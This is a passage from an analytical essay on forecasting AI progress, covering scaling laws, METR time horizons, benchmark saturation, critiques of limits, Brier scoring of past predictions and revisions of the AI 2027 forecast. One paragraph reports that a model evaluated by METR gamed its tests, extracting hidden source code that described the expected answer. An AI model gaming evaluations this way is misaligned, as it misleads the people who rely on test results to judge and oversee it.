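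Thinking time has a different limit, because the customer pays for it with every use. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A program can check whether software runs, but it can't easily check whether a translated speech will offend its audience, so a ministry shouldn't assume that AI will improve as quickly at its translators' work as at its programmers'.

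### Sudden abilities and smooth errors

Even if we could perfectly forecast a model's error, we would not know what the model could do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, such as adding three-digit numbers. As models grew, their scores on these tasks stayed close to zero and then climbed steeply. If important abilities emerge this way, we cannot predict them from tests on small models.

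Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps often came from how researchers scored the tests. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, the sharp jumps became smooth improvements when researchers scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

For example, if a task has ten steps that must all be right, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^10.

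| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

Measuring single steps would show steady improvement throughout, while measuring only finished tasks would show almost no improvement until about 80%, and then a sudden jump.

Employers pay for finished tasks, so a sudden jump in how often a model finishes them is real to employers. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that the jump need not be a surprise if someone can measure the model's accuracy on each step. This is easy for arithmetic, but nobody has a list of the steps in a job such as negotiating a contract, let alone a model's accuracy on each.

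Newer attempts to predict benchmark scores have had mixed success. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's results on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to the set-up could also reverse a trend. A forecaster can therefore be confident about a larger model's error but have little idea how it will score on a particular test.

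Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish between them. Scores that level off near 100% are therefore no evidence that progress has stopped. Some test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without improving the skill, so a steep rise may partly reflect memorized answers.

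Equal gains in score also don't mean equal gains in ability. No measure of AI works like temperature, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). Going from 98% to 99% on a test halves the failures, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. Lewis thinks scores can usually rank models but can't show how far apart they are. If so, a chart of scores isn't enough to support claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall".

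### Measuring ability in human hours

The most influential answer to this problem is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

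METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system about six times on each task and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time people took. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take on a task, not how long the system works alone, since it usually finishes much faster. The system's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third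 and had mixed results on the rest.

METR has changed its tasks along the way, so the figures in this table are only roughly comparable.

| METR's estimate published | System | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | About 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
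| November 2026 | Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

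These rates soon lead to very different forecasts. Starting from 40 hours, two more years of doubling every seven months gives about 430 hours (eleven working weeks), while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 4,000 hours (two working years).

The estimates for single models are much less certain than they look on the chart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the model failed few of the tasks in the set. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update includes longer tasks, but the figures for how long they take humans are mostly estimates, because few people will pay several experts to spend weeks on the same task.

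Some of this uncertainty matters less than it seems. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures allowing for errors in the times humans took on the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, it could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, and this possible bias has not been tested.

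Equal multiplications of AI time horizons may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth before 2025 was thus easier to achieve than the growth since then, which makes the recent trend more impressive.

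Models have also begun to exploit the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the estimated horizon depended heavily on how it counted the runs with cheating. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, so this problem could grow as training improves.

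A planner also has to check which success rate a time horizon assumes. Suppose a system is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task and has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Its 80% horizon is then about 13 hours, and its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes. A ministry that can tolerate at most one bad treaty in a hundred should plan around the 99% horizon. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% because measuring them would require many more tasks.

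### From scores to useful work

Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and come with instructions and a result that a program can score. METR warns that its horizons describe what a newly hired outsider could do, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its researchers also found that performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result. However, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends, from different starting points, in areas beyond software such as self-driving and computer use.

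The November update adds a few tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below the bar.

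Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models tasks from its own real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, an article on the results, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

The largest claimed gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026). Naam compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies with the horizons expected from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which was about nine minutes.

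Part of this gap probably comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who have never seen the project, while a company's own engineers know it well. If a change takes an engineer ten minutes but would take a newcomer an hour, it counts as six times as long on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges that some internal tasks may also have been impossible. Still, it would take many such corrections to close a 41-fold gap.

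A factor of 41 is about 5.4 doublings, so what it means for a plan depends on the growth rate. If horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, real work is only 19 months behind the benchmarks. If they double once a year, it is more than five years behind. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle how fast horizons on real work are growing, but forecasters should want this measurement repeated more than any other.

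The value of AI work also depends on how long it takes to check. Suppose a translator needs 60 minutes for a document, and an AI draft is good enough 80% of the time. If checking takes 15 minutes and she translates the failures from scratch, she spends an average of 15 + 0.2 × 60, or 27 minutes, per document. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average is 57 minutes, so using the AI saves her only 3.

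That may help explain a trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues describe. Experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% figure is out of date, but anyone who relies on staff estimates of how much time AI saves could still be misled.

High scores on separate skills also may not show that AI can do a job that requires them together. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) makes this point about customer service. Having one system that handles language well and another that handles images well doesn't prove that anyone can combine them to do the work of an employee who needs both skills.

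### Testing predictions of failure

These gaps encourage people to predict that current methods will fail. Such predictions should meet the same standard as confident dates for AGI by specifying what machines will be unable to do, by what date and on what test.

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws are only observations that might stop holding. He was right about that, but the title was a poor forecast. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and deep learning has since produced most of the abilities described above. Marcus can reply that today's systems also run code and use proof checkers, which is closer to the mixture of learning and symbolic reasoning he recommended. That is a reasonable defence of his research advice, but the systems learned to use those tools through more deep learning.

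Marcus made a much better prediction later that year, when he offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would fail at least three of five tasks by 2029. One task was to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. Another was to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. AI has made great progress on the second. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines that a computer checked. That proof is not evidence that AI can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Because Marcus named specific tasks and a date, people can check in 2029 whether he was right.

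Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made a more technical argument against language models. A model writes one token at a time, and if each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that *n* tokens stay on course is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. The ten-step table uses the same calculation, and both assume that no error is ever corrected.

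Models now find and correct many of their own mistakes. If a model makes an error on 10% of steps and corrects four in five of those errors, 98% of its steps end up right, and its chance of getting all ten steps of a task right rises from 35% to 82%. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

LeCun also argued in 2022 that a model trained purely on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. His broader view, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, is that current systems lack a model of the world and need a different design to acquire one. That could still be right about robots, but the example shows that a plausible principle can lead to a wrong prediction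 about a particular task.

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI. He says that "many, many key technical innovations" are missing and that simply scaling language models "won't be nearly enough". He may be right, but he doesn't say which innovations are missing or what result would change his mind. Developers have also gone beyond scaling by adding reinforcement learning, thinking time and tools. And his claim concerns only superintelligence. Even if it is true, a far less capable system could still replace a ministry's translators.

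That same month, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of an essay for MIT Technology Review, that the summer's mathematical results from AI were less novel than they looked. This was a fair challenge, because claims about novelty need checking case by case. But the Riemann hypothesis was resolved two months later, and few problems are less routine.

ARC-AGI is the closest thing to a neutral test of such disputes, because its designers try to find puzzles that people can solve and AI can't. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2,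 OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and Astra later scored 95.8%.

Within eight months, Astra's 100% score showed that the March result was not a limit of current methods. That score also needs careful interpretation, because Astra achieved it on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The software around a model can evidently add about 30 points to its score. Developers also had eight months to prepare for a known kind of puzzle, so the result is better evidence that they can solve a kind of problem once someone has defined it than that their models can cope with anything new.

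### Can anyone prove a limit?

Some arguments would make this testing unnecessary. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. He reasoned that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, nobody could have fully described the transformer in 2010 without inventing it.

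Popper's argument rules out forecasting what a future discovery will contain, but not forecasting that some discovery will come. Chip engineers in 1985 couldn't have described the transistors of 2005, but they could estimate well how small they would be. Popper also accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. Hoffmann and colleagues made one when they calculated how large a model to build with Gopher's compute and then built it, which required no new idea.

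So Popper's objection doesn't rule out a forecast that relies on known methods and more resources. A forecast that relies on an idea nobody has had yet can at best be based on how often such ideas have appeared before. The same limit applies to sceptics, because anyone who says that AGI is many innovations away is claiming to know something about what those innovations are, or at least how hard they will be to find.

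Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that building human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. They consider an engineer who can use any learning method and has perfect data on how people behave in different situations. She has to produce a program of limited size whose behaviour passes as human noticeably more often than chance would. They prove that if a method could always do this efficiently, it could also solve a problem that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. A method counts as efficient here if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

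Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He mainly objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method can cope with every pattern of behaviour the data might contain, but human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern. Similarly, nobody knows an efficient method for solving all possible Sudoku grids of unlimited size, yet people solve the ones in newspapers.

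Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that real learning systems learn some patterns more easily than others. His reply is convincing because the proof uses no fact about people that would make their behaviour especially hard to learn. The same reasoning would therefore seem to rule out learning many things that machines have already learned.

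The proof also depends on an unproved assumption about computation, and one well-known assumption of that kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026. It held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

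But van Rooij and colleagues need only a weaker assumption, that some problems in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) have no efficient solution even for computers that use random numbers. Nobody has proved or disproved this assumption. It would be false if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, but that question is also unresolved.

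The refutation does weaken the practical meaning of "intractable". People often take it to mean that the time needed grows like 2^*n*, where *n* is the size of the problem. If the time grew like 2^√*n*, the problem would still be formally intractable, but at *n* = 400 it would take about a million steps, whereas 2^400 is a 121-digit number. At *n* = 10,000, even the slower growth gives about 10^30 steps, far too many to carry out. A proof of intractability shows how difficulty grows, but not how difficult any particular task is, so a ministry can't use one to determine which translation tasks will stay out of reach in 2035.

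## Scoring past forecasts of AI progress

A ministry can check how accurate earlier predictions of AI progress were, even though it can't use trends or proofs to determine exactly what machines will translate in 2035. People usually remember the researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, who greatly overestimated progress, but since 2021 forecasters have more often underestimated it.

### How to score a forecast

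To be scored, a forecast must specify in advance a question, a date, a probability and a resolution, which is the rule for deciding what happened. "AI will transform translation" can't be scored because it specifies none of these. A version that could be scored is "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2028 our reviewers will pass 95 of 100 randomly chosen machine translations unchanged."

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the reviewers pass the translations, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If they don't, it scores (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

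False certainty scores badly on this measure. Suppose events of some kind happen 73% of the time. A forecaster who says 73% every time will average about 0.20. One who calls them all inevitable will average 0.27, which is worse than the score for always saying 50%.

A single forecast's score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Judging calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, requires dozens of resolved forecasts. Weather forecasters get a new result every day, whereas the first arrival of AGI can provide only one.

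That is the main reason why nobody can yet score AGI forecasts properly. Sarma and colleagues add that most early predictions had vague targets, and that skill at short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to a long-term, vague one. The forecasts that have come due so far are also a biased sample, because they are only the ones that named an early date. They all failed, but this would be true even if most forecasters turn out to be right, since a forecast of 2040 can't be scored yet.

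The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts and skilled forecasters, handles the vagueness of "AGI" by letting its own members decide when it has arrived. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), more than half of the panel must agree that a system on sale beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050.

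### Early predictions and funding collapses

Machine translation was one of the first disappointments. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machine translation in important fields might be achieved within five years, perhaps three. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The government then cut most of its funding for machine translation.

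Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made bolder predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They wrote that within ten years a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", and would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. That prediction is hard to score because they didn't say who would count the theories.

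In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT was "convinced" in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him.

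| Prediction | Due | What happened | Which claim failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important fields | 1959 | Useful systems spread decades later | Timing, and continuation for some years |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: chess champion | 1968 | A computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Timing only |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: important theorem | 1968 | 1996 or 2026, depending on "important" | Timing only |
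| Simon, 1965: any work | 1985 | Not yet | Timing |
| Minsky, 1967: nearly all of intellect | About the 1990s | Much of it since 2020 | Timing |

In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill compared such promises with the results. He found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He put much of the blame on combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. A program that considers ten options at each step has 100 sequences to check after two steps and ten billion after ten, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. Britain withdrew most of its support for AI research, and the US military's research agency also cut its spending.

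Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs built from hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules. Japan started a ten-year "Fifth Generation" computer project in 1982, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. The market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed in 1987, and governments and companies cut funding again.

Chess programs kept improving through both collapses, partly because computers kept getting faster. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs since 1965 and extended the line. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts that they correctly predicted a machine would overtake Kasparov in 1997. Simon and Newell's forecast of the same event was off by 29 years. Russell and Norvig had a much easier task, because they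 were forecasting two years ahead rather than ten, but they also had a trend to extrapolate.

The claim that progress will continue failed for a while in machine translation, at least in the United States. A ministry that stopped training translators in 1954 would have needed the people it didn't train for their entire careers. These episodes also bear on the claim that progress is unavoidable, because officials and investors made decisions that slowed the field for years, although they didn't stop it permanently or try to.

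The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that the early optimists mistook a first success for a first step towards the goal, when it might not lead there at all. He compared them to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. The man does get closer, and he can report steady gains until he reaches the top. The Georgetown program fits the comparison well, since adding words and rules to it did not produce a good translator.

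Dreyfus's warning is useful, but we can't use it to identify which successes won't lead to the larger goal. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, and it was a step towards crossing the Atlantic. Dreyfus himself had trouble judging this. In a 1965 paper for RAND, he mocked chess programs for being unable to play even amateur chess, and two years later a chess program called Mac Hack beat him. A planner should therefore ask what remains to be done after a new success, and whether there is evidence that the same method can do it.

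### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to look beyond famous examples in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. They reduced each of these dates to a single year and compared it with the year the person made the prediction.

More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as predictions that had already failed. They found no support for a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

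The comparison with non-experts was wrong. In 2016 Katja Grace reported that it came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Sarma and colleagues still cited the comparison in 2026 as evidence that expert forecasts are unreliable. The collection was also not a random sample, because it contains only forecasts that people chose to publish and somebody later found, which probably favours striking claims.

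The finding about 15 to 25 years has held up better, but it doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were unreasonable. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after 20 years is 0.966^20, or about 50%, so this person can say "20 years" today and again in ten years without being inconsistent. Repeating the forecast is unreasonable only if evidence that should have changed the 3.4% has appeared in the meantime.

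Forecast dates for AGI have stopped moving later. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, which cut the expected wait from about fifty years to about seven. The site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than most. Forecasts in large surveys of AI researchers also moved earlier.

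### Forecasts that were too low

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their first-year predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
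| Recognising video actions | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasters started. They expected it to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt wrote at the time was faster than he had thought likely. It passed 50% in less than a year. The forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve, but they were close on video and slightly too optimistic about altered images.

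A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began the same summer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of their questions had resolved by mid-2025. Some participants were experts in a subject such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores AI later achieved.

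| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.50 and the superforecasters' is 0.77. Both groups would have done better by saying 50% each time. If the three results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 740 chance of all three happening. They weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all three scores, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to three. The superforecasters' real skill at forecasting in general did not prevent these errors on AI, though the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions.

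LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026 began to look low even sooner. Asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year, the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, so nearly all the growth the panellists expected by December had already happened.

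The same experts gave a 50% chance that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of its estimate at 50%. If that ratio still holds, November's horizon of about a working week at 50% means seven or eight hours at 80%, so AI may soon reach the eight-hour mark, three years early. Superforecasters on the panel who answered both times raised their expected impact of AI by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 over nine months, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century".

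Some recent forecasts of AI progress were too high. Forecasters in one survey expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, but the best result was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Even a careful forecaster can err in opposite directions on related questions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on easily checked tasks are around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, up from its author's earlier expectation of about 4 times. It also estimates that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than METR's.

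### Forecasts and the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison, because a computer can check a proof. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal performance by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal performance in July 2025.

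AI then moved from contest problems to open ones within a year. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. By July the Fable model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, which Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. In November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

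The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. It happened about fourteen months after the survey closed.

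An expert who gave the event an 81% chance gets an excellent Brier score of 0.04, and one who gave it 30% gets 0.49. But a good score on a question with a 2040 deadline doesn't show that the expert expected the event as early as 2026. Forecasters who want credit for predicting how soon it would happen have to give probabilities for several dates.

The proof also settles what remained of Simon and Newell's prediction about an "important" theorem. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The prediction came true 28 years late if that result was important enough, or 58 years late if only a theorem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis counts. The two figures differ only because the prediction didn't specify what would count as important.

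Dreyfus's warning against mistaking early success for progress toward the final goal still applies to these results. They came in a field where a computer can check every step, which a ministry cannot do with its treaties. Several of the prize problems also remain open, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, so even the claim that AI has solved mathematics would be premature.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

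The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he wrote an account of the next five years that his co-author Scott Alexander later called a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

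Many readers took the title as a prediction that all this would happen in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. The most likely year can still be unlikely, as when a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 15%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that about four in five of the futures they considered were slower.

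Lifland and Kokotajlo have since graded their own forecasts in public, which few forecasters do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

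A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the developers' own work, had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. This objection is serious because the scenario's whole forecast depends on uplift. A respondent pointed out that revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction, which suggests customers were getting real use out of the systems.

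The authors' dates moved later, and then earlier again:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 2027 most likely, medians later |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely in 2027 |

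The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts an automated coder as achieved once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, met once the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The latest revision is the largest. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

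Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In the August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Eli Lifland had also written that his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than an earlier model's date of December 2028. By November, he expected something more capable than a superhuman coder in 2027.

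Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, and it is a good sign that these revisions went in both directions, because someone whose dates always move the same way could have moved them sooner. But a swing this large within three months also means that the August forecast was too narrow, or that the November revision was too large a response to a single report. METR's figure is an estimate, not a resolved outcome. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the August model would look much better.

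Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are revising their views too quickly. He writes that Anthropic's acceleration is evidence about automating AI research, but not about the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to systems that outperform experts at nearly everything. That step may need data from fields where success is hard to judge. He also suspects that extra compute for experiments explains part of the acceleration. His first point matters most for a ministry, because its translators work in a field where success is hard to judge. It is reasonable to move forecast dates earlier after METR's report, but by less for translation than for AI research.

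Comparing these forecasts over time takes some care because the milestones changed and, since August, the forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. So if a government imposes a pause in 2027, nobody will be able to score the November forecast as wrong.

### Which signals deserve weight

Because so few forecasts have resolved, Sarma and colleagues ranked the available signals by robustness (how consistent and independent the evidence is) rather than by how well the evidence predicts a date.

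| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | High | Necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants are not typical |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may break if methods or tests change |
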